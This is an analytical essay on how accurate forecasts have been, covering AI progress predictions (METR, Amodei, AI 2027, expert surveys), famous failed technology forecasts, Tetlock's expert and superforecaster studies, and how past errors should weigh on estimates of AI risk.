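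In February 2026 METR reported different results from a second experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, though the margins of error for both groups included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part, or held back tasks, rather than risk having to work without AI. The first trial therefore shouldn't count as evidence that AI slows programmers down in 2026. The original forecasts were still wrong, because they were about the tools of early 2025.

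### Amodei's 90% of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He did not say whose code he meant. That October he claimed that the 90% figure was already true at Anthropic and at several companies it worked with.

Anthropic's figures suggest that Amodei was too early. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company says that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged (accepted into its shared code base) in May 2026. If the share had passed 90%, the company would probably have said so. Both claims could be true if Amodei was counting code that nobody merged, but merged code is the better measure because a model can produce any amount of code that its users throw away. The share across all companies is probably lower, because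 few rely on AI as heavily as a company that makes it.

Still, Amodei was right that the share would rise very fast. Anthropic says it was in the low single digits before February 2025. Someone who expected the share at Anthropic to stay below half would have been further off than he was.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much of a programmer's job it does. Amodei said programmers would still have to specify what a program should do. In METR's first trial, programmers took longer to finish tasks when AI wrote code for them.

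### AI 2027, graded by its authors

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and then improve extremely quickly. The authors later graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace and judged that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

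AI 2027 predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld by the middle of 2025. Agents passed 65% on OSWorld later than predicted, and the best score by the end of the year was 72.6%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was then 80.9%, still short of the forecast, perhaps because some of the benchmark's tests are faulty.

In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, reaching that point would take about 35 months, until early 2028. This estimate assumes a constant pace, but the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, so an early delay could grow or shrink.

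The authors deserve credit for publishing a grade that showed they had been too optimistic about speed. But they chose which predictions to count and how to weigh them, and a descriptive prediction is easier to grade as "on schedule" than a numerical one. The annual State of AI Report has the same problem. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among graded predictions from 2018 to 2024. The predictions had no probabilities attached, so the 53% hit rate can't show whether the report's writers were overconfident.

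### Benchmarks, work and money

The people in AI Digest's survey who forecast benchmark scores well were much further off on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales extended over a full year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. AI Digest had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The same growth from the correct starting point would have produced a forecast of about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains about 40% of the gap. The rest came from expecting revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4 when it grew by a factor of 4.8.

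They overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Their forecasts about dangerous capabilities had mixed results. They put the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating during 2025 at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasters' average Brier score was 0.26, about what they would have got by saying 50% each time. The outcomes also depended on how OpenAI chose to rate its own products.

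Forecasters on Metaculus made similar errors in an earlier contest. They underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Their forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but the error was small enough that it could have been chance. The large underestimate of revenue in 2025 is therefore not part of an established pattern.

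Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that models were getting more impressive as fast as the optimists predicted but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predicted. The errors about benchmarks and programmers' speed fit his view, while the revenue figures seem to contradict it. But fast revenue growth is good evidence of demand and weaker evidence that AI has made workers more productive, because what customers pay depends on what they believe the product does for them. The programmers in METR's first trial, for example, would have paid for tools that were slowing them down.

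One likely reason for the difference is that benchmark tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, which makes it easier for developers to improve their systems on them. RE-Bench's tasks, for example, give quick feedback, while real AI research involves enormous code bases and many jobs running at once. But this comparison relies on few cases, because nearly all the forecasts about work that have clear outcomes are about programming, and most forecasts about economy-wide growth or employment are for dates that haven't arrived yet.

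### Why moving dates are not scores

No forecast of when human-level AI will arrive has come true, so people often judge these forecasts by how they have changed over time. AI Impacts and its collaborators asked AI researchers in three surveys when each of two developments would have a 50% chance of having happened. The table gives the median answers.

| Survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply |
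|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for machines that can do every task hardly changed, while the date for every job slipped by 26 years. By 2023, the two dates were 13 and 48 years earlier than in 2022. The two questions describe almost the same thing, since a machine that can do every task can do every job, yet the 2023 answers were 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the time it takes to deploy technology, but both questions told researchers to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption. It seems more likely that many of them had no settled forecast and reacted to the wording.

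Forecasts on Metaculus moved further, from about 50 years away to about five years away in 2025, or roughly 2030. By July 2026 the site's median forecast for the "first general AI system" had moved later, to October 2032. In late 2025 Kokotajlo also moved his estimate from around 2027 to around 2030.

When forecasters move their dates earlier, the older forecasts may have been too late, but the new dates could also be wrong. We can only find out when such a system arrives or fails to arrive. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. If someone thinks next year's news is equally likely to raise their estimate to 35% or lower it to 5%, their estimate now should be 20%. If they were sure they would say 35% next year, they should say it already. A long run of changes in one direction therefore suggests that forecasters have been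 slow to react, though a series of real surprises would look the same.

Forecast dates can also move without anyone changing their mind. Someone who gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving in each year will have a median date about 13 and a half years away. If it still hasn't arrived after five years, the same 5% estimate will make their median date five years later than before.

Average forecasts can also change between surveys because different people answer. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by asking the same 264 experts and superforecasters, in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, about AI's impact by 2040. On a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These people changed their views, but that doesn't show whether they are now more accurate.

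Sarma and colleagues conclude that predictions of specific dates for general AI have no track record. As support, they cite Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts and non-experts predict similar dates for AI, but Grace had shown ten years earlier that this finding was a mistake.

In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that general AI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happens at all. The panel's future opinion will eventually settle the forecast, which gives the question a clear answer but can confuse readers. According to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its report of an earlier question of this kind, which had asked how panellists would judge the future rather than how likely that future was.

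In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that general AI exists. Their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83 if he does, and both will be below 0.01 if he doesn't.

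## What the wrong forecasts have in common, and how often experts are wrong

The best-known forecasts in the earlier sections were wrong in both directions, over horizons from a few hours to almost thirty years.

| Forecast | Kind of claim | Error | Horizon | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koreans could not master steelmaking (early 1960s) | Doubt about ability | Too pessimistic | None stated | Present limit taken as fixed |
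| A foundry in Taiwan would lack customers (1985–86) | Doubt about a market | Too pessimistic, though right for about four years | None stated | Present limit taken as fixed |
| Making more chips in America is futile (2022) | Doubt about a policy | Partly too pessimistic so far | None stated | Unclear |
| China needs "many, many years" for EUV (2025) | Doubt | Probably wrong about a prototype, open for a usable machine | Vague | Unclear |
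| Power from atoms is "moonshine" (1933) | Impossibility claim | Too pessimistic | None stated (a reactor took nine years) | Present limit taken as fixed |
| About 1,000 American reactors by 2000 (early 1970s) | Point forecast | Almost ten times too high | Nearly 30 years | Exponential growth misjudged |
| 244 GW of solar power by 2030 (2009) | Conditional projection | Too low | 21 years (passed after seven) | Exponential growth misjudged |
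| Widespread Year 2000 failures (late 1990s) | Warning | Too severe | A few years | People responded, and the danger was overrated |
| Up to 1.4 million Ebola cases (2014) | Conditional projection | Too high | Four months | Exponential growth misjudged |
| American COVID-19 cases by 29 March 2020 | Panel forecast | Too low | Under two weeks | Exponential growth misjudged |
| 3% chance of over 200,000 COVID-19 cases (2020) | Probability | Too low | One month | Exponential growth misjudged |
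| 510,000 British deaths with no response (2020) | Conditional projection | Untested | One epidemic | None, as the condition never held |
| 96,000 Swedish deaths (2020) | Projection, partly presented as a forecast | Too high | Under three months | People responded |
| A computer as chess champion (1957) | Date | 30 years too early | Ten years | Exponential growth misjudged |
| Researchers will give up on general AI (1973) | Forecast of decline | Too pessimistic | 25 years | Present limit taken as fixed |
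| Go programs will need "maybe ten years" (2014) | Date | Too late | Ten years (took about two) | Present limit taken as fixed |
| Stop training radiologists (2016) | Date and advice | Too early about jobs | Five to ten years | Capability confused with use |
| Driverless cars in large numbers (2016) | Dates | Too early | One to five years | Capability confused with use |
| 12.7% on the MATH benchmark (2021) | Probability distribution | Too low | Ten months | None, a sudden jump |
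| AI will cut programmers' time by 24% (2025) | Point forecast | Wrong direction | Hours | Capability confused with use |

The last column is a simplification, because most of these errors had more than one cause. Also, someone who already knows the outcome can fit almost any wrong forecast to one of four broad causes.

### Four causes

People who assume a current limit is permanent often describe the present accurately. Rutherford was right about firing protons at atoms but could not have known about fission, and Rémi Coulom knew the Go programs of 2014 well but had only early signs of what neural networks would do. People who doubted Korea and Taiwan had less excuse, because the skills those countries lacked already existed in Japan and America, and people could learn them. But many limits do last. Turkey's steel industry kept depending on foreign engineers, and a forecaster who expected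 every obstacle to be overcome would have believed Simon's mistaken claim that machines would be able to do any human job by the 1980s.

Forecasters misjudge exponential growth in both directions, so telling them to take it more seriously would correct some of these errors and make others worse. The International Energy Agency and the American COVID-19 panel expected too little growth. The CDC's Ebola modellers and the Atomic Energy Commission extended a trend for too long. (Simon and Newell underestimated a different kind of exponential growth, in the number of chess positions a program has to examine.)

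One useful check is how close a projection comes to a natural ceiling. Solar panels made well under 1% of the world's electricity in 2009, so they had plenty of room to grow, while 1.4 million Ebola cases would have meant infecting about a third of Liberia's population. The check would not have caught the Atomic Energy Commission's error, because American demand for electricity slowed long before it reached any obvious ceiling.

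When people respond to a danger, a forecast that leaves out their response will usually be too gloomy. Forecasters can easily use this as an excuse, and the Ebola and Year 2000 cases show that the excuse may be only partly true. People's response to a forecast can also make it come true, as investors' doubts about foundries could have done.

Geoffrey Hinton and the carmakers confused what a machine could do with how widely people would use it. Lewis Strauss similarly ignored most of what customers pay for when he promised electricity "too cheap to meter." But use can also exceed expectations. In 2025, AI companies' revenue grew much faster than forecasters expected.

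Some cases fit none of these causes. The MATH forecast would have been too high if Google's researchers had announced their result a day later. In 1969 the World Bank objected to a Korean steel mill that nobody ended up building. It is too early to explain Morris Chang's error about American chipmaking, because he may turn out to be partly right.

### Why famous failures can't give an error rate

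Readers can't use the table to estimate how often experts are wrong, because most of the forecasts are there for being famous, and many became famous for being wrong. An error rate is the number of failures divided by the total number of forecasts, and a list of failures leaves out the total. Suppose experts make 100,000 forecasts and a writer picks the 50 most embarrassing. The writer has 1,000 to choose from if 1% of the forecasts were badly wrong, and 30,000 if 30% were. The list has 50 entries either way, so readers can't tell from it which error rate is correct.

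Lists of successes have the same defect. Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock point out in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that pundits make so many predictions that a few are bound to be right. In 2014, journalists praised Isaac Asimov for the accuracy of his 1964 predictions about that year, but Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, know of no one who scored them systematically. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, complains that most arguments he has seen about long-range forecasting are purely anecdotal.

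### The five computers

Some famous failed forecasts are also fictitious. *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005) reports that Kevin Maney, a journalist who wrote a biography of IBM's Thomas Watson, checked about half a dozen popular quotations from technology leaders and found only one to be genuine. Maney chose quotations that everyone in the industry repeated, so one in six isn't an estimate for all such quotations. Still, his result suggests checking the original source of any quotation found in a list.

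The best-known of them is Watson's supposed remark in 1943, "I think there is a world market for maybe five computers." The earliest version that Fred Shapiro, the editor of the Yale Book of Quotations, had found for his book was in a 1981 collection of mistaken predictions. In *Our Daily Bleg*, Shapiro quotes IBM's explanation that people misunderstood something Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told shareholders on 28 April 1953.

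The younger Watson was describing a sales trip for one model, the IBM 701, which rented for at least $12,000 a month. IBM had shown the plans to about 20 organisations that might want the machine. It expected five orders and got 18. If IBM's explanation is right, people turned the expected result of one trip into a limit on world demand, then attributed it to Watson's more famous father and dated it ten years earlier. IBM did underestimate orders by a factor of 3.6, but it discovered the error almost at once and was happy to report it.

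Some experts did believe something similar. *Three digital computers* (Landau, 2008), a post on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, quotes a 1969 lecture by Lord Bowden, who joined the British computer maker Ferranti in 1950. Bowden recalled that Douglas Hartree, a leading expert on calculating machines, told him that three computers then under construction could do all the calculations Britain would ever need. If Bowden remembered correctly, Hartree assumed that people would never need to do more calculations than they were already doing. Landau doesn't know whether the story is connected to the Watson quotation.

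The computer engineer Gordon Bell noted that even the invented Watson forecast would have held for about ten years if Watson had made it in 1943.

The quotation still circulates as fact. It heads a list on the University of Cape Town's *I think there is a world market for maybe five computers*, which also includes a prediction attributed to Popular Mechanics in 1949 that computers of the future might weigh only 1.5 tons. The writer correctly predicted that computers would shrink, but readers laugh at the line because computers became far lighter than that.

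### Tetlock's experts and the chimpanzee

To estimate how often experts are wrong, a researcher has to collect forecasts before the outcomes are known and then score them all. Tetlock did this for almost twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 experts worked on politics and economics, typically had a doctorate, and averaged 12 years' experience. For most questions, they divided ten points among three outcomes, such as whether a governing party would lose strength, keep it or gain it. *Journal of Accountancy* counts 82,361 predictions, while Gardner and Tetlock give about 28,000. Both figures probably describe the same data, because 28,000 questions with three outcomes each would produce about 84,000 probabilities.

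The experts were often wrong when they were sure. A review of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) reports that events happened about 15% of the time when the experts gave them little or no chance, and failed to happen about 27% of the time when the experts considered them sure things.

Tetlock compared the experts with an imaginary chimpanzee that picks answers by throwing darts, which amounts to giving each outcome a one-in-three chance. On average, the experts were only slightly more accurate than the chimpanzee, and slightly less accurate than a rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models were the most accurate.

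A forecaster can know a lot and still score worse than the chimpanzee. With the Brier score averaged over the three outcomes, the chimpanzee always scores 0.22. An expert who gives one outcome 100% scores 0 when right and 0.67 when wrong, so the expert has to be right two thirds of the time to match the chimpanzee. An expert who is always certain and is right 60% of the time, nearly twice as often as chance, scores 0.27, which is worse than the chimpanzee's score.

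The experts in this study beat chance, though not by much. Many people have reduced the results to the claim that experts are no better than monkeys, and Journal of Accountancy says almost exactly that. The experts also did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates who answered the same kind of questions, a result that Collins stresses in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* but few commentators mention. The study therefore supports replacing an expert's intuition with a trend or a statistical model, but not with the opinion of someone who knows less.

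Collins also reports an objection from the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks the test was too hard on experts. Tetlock asked about things that were hard to predict and offered only plausible answers, which helped the chimpanzee. If he had also asked whether the economy would grow by a million per cent, the experts would have easily beaten the chimpanzee. Any error rate depends on how hard the questions are, so there is no single figure for how often experts are wrong. The objection does not explain why the experts lost to simple extrapolation, which was tested on the same questions.

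Style of thinking made a difference to forecasters' accuracy, but years of experience and working on one's own subject did not. Tetlock used "hedgehogs" for people who applied one big idea to everything, and "foxes" for people who combined many sources and doubted grand theories. The foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. When events surprised them, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% as much as their own earlier statements required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

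Experts whose forecasts had failed often told Tetlock that they had nearly been right, or that they had made "the right mistake" because it is better to be safe than sorry. The second defence can be valid for someone issuing a warning. Tetlock changed the scoring to allow for such arguments, but the hedgehogs still did worse.

### The tournaments that found superforecasters

Tetlock next tested whether people could do better. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency for American intelligence services, began a tournament in which five teams forecast political and economic events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, started with about 2,400 volunteers and assigned them to different conditions to test the effects of training and teamwork.

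Each year the project called roughly the most accurate 2% of its forecasters superforecasters. They were picked for their results, like the entries on a list of famous predictions, so some were bound to have been lucky. But unlike such a list, the project kept scoring them. If their success had been mainly luck, they would have fallen back towards the average the next year, but as a group they stayed well ahead.

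AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the best forecasters were more intelligent, more knowledgeable about politics and more open-minded than the others. They also spent more time deliberating and updated their forecasts more.

Some of this can be taught, though the effect is modest. About an hour of training in probability reduced Brier scores by roughly 6 to 11%, which would lower a score of 0.20 to about 0.18. Most of the questions closed within a year, so the tournament gives little evidence of how well superforecasters predict further ahead.

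### Social scientists in the pandemic

In 2020 the Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of researchers, tested whether social scientists could predict changes in the things they study (*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, 2023). It gave teams more than three years of monthly American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. In May 2020, 86 teams forecast one or more of these measures for each of the next 12 months. In a second round that November, 120 teams forecast the following six months.

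The researchers divided each team's average error by the average change from one month to the next in the earlier data. A score of 1 means the forecasts missed by as much as the measure used to change in a month. In the first round, the average scores on the 12 measures ranged from about 1 to about 6, and nine were clearly worse than 1. The test was severe, because it compared forecasts up to a year ahead, during a pandemic, with one-month changes in calmer times.

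Comparisons over the same months are fairer. The researchers compared the social scientists' forecasts with those from three simple methods: the historical average, a straight-line trend, and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds typical past changes. The social scientists beat all three on only one of the 12 measures in the first round and on five in the second. In the first round, they were significantly more accurate than 802 members of the public on four measures and not significantly different on the other eight.

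Some accounts overstate how badly the experts did. In the second round, the experts beat the average of the simple methods on seven topics and were clearly worse on one. UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change* says they lagged behind that average on eight topics, but that figure comes from the comparison with earlier monthly changes. The article also says that the experts were often worse than the public, but the difference was not significant on any measure.

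About half of the teams used no statistical model and relied on theory or intuition. In the first round their forecasts were no better than the public's, while teams that modelled the data did better. Teams also tended to be more accurate if they used simpler models, had published research on the topic, or had entered a forecasting tournament before. A team's confidence in its forecasts was unrelated to its accuracy. These are correlations, since the teams chose their own methods. All the team characteristics and methods together explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy.

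Grossmann, Hutcherson and Varnum, who helped to lead the project, add in *The limits of expert judgment* (2023) that social scientists were less confident than laypeople. Both groups forecast poorly, so the scientists' lower confidence counts in their favour.

### What improves accuracy

Averaging several people's forecasts is the most dependable improvement, and simple arithmetic explains why. If *m* is the average of a group's probabilities *p* for an event with outcome *o*, then

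(*m* − *o*)² = average of (*p* − *o*)² − average of (*p* − *m*)²

The left side is the Brier score of the pooled forecast. It equals the members' average score minus a measure of how much they disagree, so it can never be worse than their average. Suppose one expert says 90%, another says 30%, and the event happens. They score 0.01 and 0.49, an average of 0.25, while their pooled forecast of 60% scores 0.16. The first expert alone would have done better, but nobody knew beforehand which expert to trust.

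Groups that disagree more therefore gain more from pooling. Collins reports that the average forecast of Tetlock's foxes beat about 70% of individual foxes, and the average forecast of his hedgehogs beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. The two averages were about equally accurate. An editor would do much better to quote the average of ten experts than one confident expert, even if all ten are hedgehogs. But pooling can't remove an error that everyone shares, as the COVID-19 panel showed in March 2020.

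Using simple trend models is the other easy way to improve forecasts. They were more accurate than the average expert in Tetlock's study and in the test of energy costs. Their general gain is harder to quantify because they become less reliable when a trend changes, as the growth of American electricity demand did after 1973.

Prompt, clear feedback probably helps too. Gardner and Tetlock note that weather forecasters, who see within days whether they were right, are among the best-calibrated professionals studied. But weather forecasters also have good models and data, so we can't attribute all of their calibration to feedback. In the pandemic study, teams that entered both rounds reduced their error for the same six months by about 22% in the second. New teams did just as well as those that had revised their earlier forecasts, which suggests that the improvement came from newer data rather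 than from the experience of having been wrong.

Forecasts over short horizons are usually more accurate, but the pandemic study has an exception here too. In its first round, forecasts for the first six months had larger errors than those for the next six. The pandemic had pushed many of the measures away from their usual levels, and they later moved back.

Methods that sound sensible can make forecasts worse. Tetlock asked experts about the chance that Canada would break up, then divided the possible futures into detailed scenarios and asked for the probability of each. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but came to 158% on average and 209% for the foxes, who could imagine too many ways for things to happen. After the foxes adjusted their figures to total 100%, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

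### Technology forecasts ten to thirty years ahead

The few studies of long-range technology forecasts appear to disagree widely. Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 predictions for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists rated the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 38 to 39% of those for ten years or less.

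The studies defined success differently. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened close to the predicted year. The margin was 30% of the forecast's horizon, so a forecast made 20 years ahead failed if the event came more than six years early or late. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a working system existed anywhere by 2020, even if no army had adopted it. A forecaster who knows roughly what engineers will build, but not when, will do well on Kott and Perconti's test and badly on Fye's.

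The 0.76 also overstates the forecasters' accuracy. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats and did not count important technologies that all five had failed to predict, an omission they acknowledge is a serious limitation. They also did not compare the score with that of a simple rule, and some of the predictions look easy. One was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, but an American one already was in the early 1990s. The five forecasters also contradicted one another. One expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another expected none on any ground or air vehicle, so at least one had to be wrong.

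Differences between fields are more informative, because the raters applied the same rules in every field, though they could skip predictions outside their expertise. Predictions about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti cite a similar result from a review of 1967 forecasts for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in other fields. The reviewer thought this was because computers were already improving steadily in 1967. Fye and colleagues compared methods and found that quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones.

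There is very little evidence about forecasts that look even further ahead. One study that Kott and Perconti cite examined 18 predictions that experts made about mental health care in 1981, and found that 13 were right after thirty years. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

Muehlhauser examined past forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that he could learn little of value from them. Many were too vague to score, and the information needed to check others was hard to find. Very few studies of such forecasts were designed to show what had made some more accurate than others.

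A better study is now possible because Tetlock collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They covered things that seldom change, such as national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to borders. They chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, so the results may not apply to fields that change quickly.

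## How far past errors should change trust in predictions about AI

People who disagree about AI often draw opposite lessons from past failed forecasts. Some point to scares that came to nothing and conclude that warnings about AI deserve less trust. Others point to experts who dismissed an invention shortly before it arrived and conclude that today's sceptics deserve less trust.

### Two readings of the record

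Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, compared fear of "killer robots" to that of weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. He wrote that people have been scared "at the rise of every technology innovation". The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes this passage in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). Jaron Lanier, another computer scientist, compared belief in an all-powerful AI to religious belief in an end of days. In Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, he also complained that inflated hopes for AI had repeatedly led to disappointments that damaged careers and companies.

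The disappointments Lanier describes are promises that failed, unlike Etzioni's examples, which are warnings that proved wrong. Failed promises are a reason to doubt early arrival dates for powerful AI, but they aren't evidence that it will be safe when it comes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, draws the opposite lesson in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argues that an important technology often seems decades away five years before it arrives, even to the scientists who are about to build it. One of his two main examples is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. The other is Fermi, who in 1939 put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10%.

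He accepts that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. But he argues that experts who don't yet see how to do something feel much the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two, so we can't tell which it is from their opinion. In a MetaFilter discussion of the essay, one reader objected that AI had the opposite problem, because it had been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive.

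Yudkowsky makes an exception for people at the centre of the work. Fermi, for example, no longer had doubts three months before his reactor ran. Wright's error may not show bad judgement. A commenter under the essay compares waiting for a breakthrough to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds.

Yudkowsky also argues that no event will convince everyone that general AI is close. In a 1968 experiment, smoke entered a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted, but only 10% did when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. A fire alarm works because everyone hears it and nobody looks foolish for leaving, and Yudkowsky expects no equivalent for AI. He could be right whether general AI is near or far.

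Russell used Rutherford's "moonshine" remark in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a reply to Lanier. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested that the danger was centuries away. Russell answered that a breakthrough may come only hours after a denial, as when Szilard thought of the chain reaction the day after Rutherford spoke. But Szilard had only an idea that day, and the first reactor took nine more years. Russell thought people should take precautions once they had a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of disaster, but he didn't claim that the story proved AI dangerous.

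Each of these writers chose a reference class that favours his conclusion. Etzioni's examples are technologies that frightened people and turned out well, so they exclude nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Russell chose technologies that arrived soon after someone dismissed them, so their examples exclude technologies that never arrived. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes several studies that compare AI today with the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Anyone who chooses those years already knows that the bomb worked. Fusion power would suggest a different lesson, because governments were funding research on it in the 1950s but nobody has yet built a fusion power station.

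### How much an expert's "impossible" should count

Suppose that one in ten proposed technologies of some kind arrives within 20 years. Experts call a technology impossible in 90% of the cases where it doesn't arrive and in 60% of the cases where it does. If they call a new one impossible, the chance that it will arrive is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.06 / 0.87 ≈ 7%

When these experts call a technology impossible, the probability that it will arrive falls from 10% to about 7%. They wrongly dismissed most of the technologies that arrived, but their verdict is still somewhat informative because they dismissed an even larger share of those that failed. We learn more when they don't call a technology impossible, because the probability then rises to 31%.

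Stories like Rutherford's are evidence only about the 60%. To estimate the 90%, someone would have to collect cases in which experts dismissed an idea and nothing came of it, and people rarely remember those. The table shows what happens if the 60% is wrong and the other numbers stay the same.

| Share of successful technologies that experts had called impossible | Chance of arrival after experts say "impossible" |
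|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 60% | 7% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 100% | 11% |

If a technology has a 10% chance of arriving and experts dismiss 90% of technologies that never arrive, their dismissal would raise that chance only to 11%, even if they also dismissed every technology that did arrive. More stories of mistaken sceptics therefore can't make a dismissal good evidence that a technology is coming. If experts dismiss 90% of the technologies that arrive and 90% of those that don't, their dismissal doesn't change the probability, which is roughly what Yudkowsky believes about experts outside the leading project. His examples can't establish this, because they cover only technologies that arrived.

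The same arithmetic applies to warnings. Suppose that 5% of suspected dangers are real, and that experts warn about 80% of the real ones and 30% of the harmless ones. A warning then raises the probability of danger from 5% to 12%. If experts warned about 60% of the harmless ones, a warning would raise it only to about 7%. A record of false alarms therefore makes a new warning weaker evidence of danger, but doesn't make it evidence of safety.

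In disputes about AI, the probability a person starts with usually matters more than the experts' track record. Someone who starts at 50% and hears the same claim that something is impossible should still put its chance at 40%.

### Are probabilities of catastrophe too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can count the accidents of similar drivers, but no set of past cases resembles extinction by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and using physics to work out how large a catastrophic one would be, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

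That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. A quarter of them said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on ordinary questions can't show whom to trust about very rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who matches the first except for never giving a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to identify the better one by Brier score with 95% confidence.

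That number is so large because their two forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough. Catching an extreme exaggerator would take even fewer. If someone gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happened, we should start to doubt the 1%, because a calibrated forecaster would see such a run only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

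Their argument is stronger for smaller risks. Checking a probability of 0.01% in the same way would take about 30,000 questions. We also can't be sure that someone who answers questions about elections or energy prices well can judge a danger unlike any in the past, however many they answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks or take up forecasting. This is plausible, but people who build AI also have reasons to believe that their work is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons the estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't make low estimates more accurate.

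Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that are "helpful even if the risk is negligible". They also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that governments should also want policies that help if the risk is high.

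A government that refuses to put a number on a risk still makes a forecast if it acts as if the risk were zero. If it rejects a cheap precaution purely because of its cost, it is acting as if the disaster were very unlikely.

Probabilities can also be useful for events with no close precedent. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, and Russia invaded on 24 February. One success can't show that they were well calibrated, and an invasion is much more like past events than extinction is. But readers learned more from these probabilities than they would have from the word "possible".

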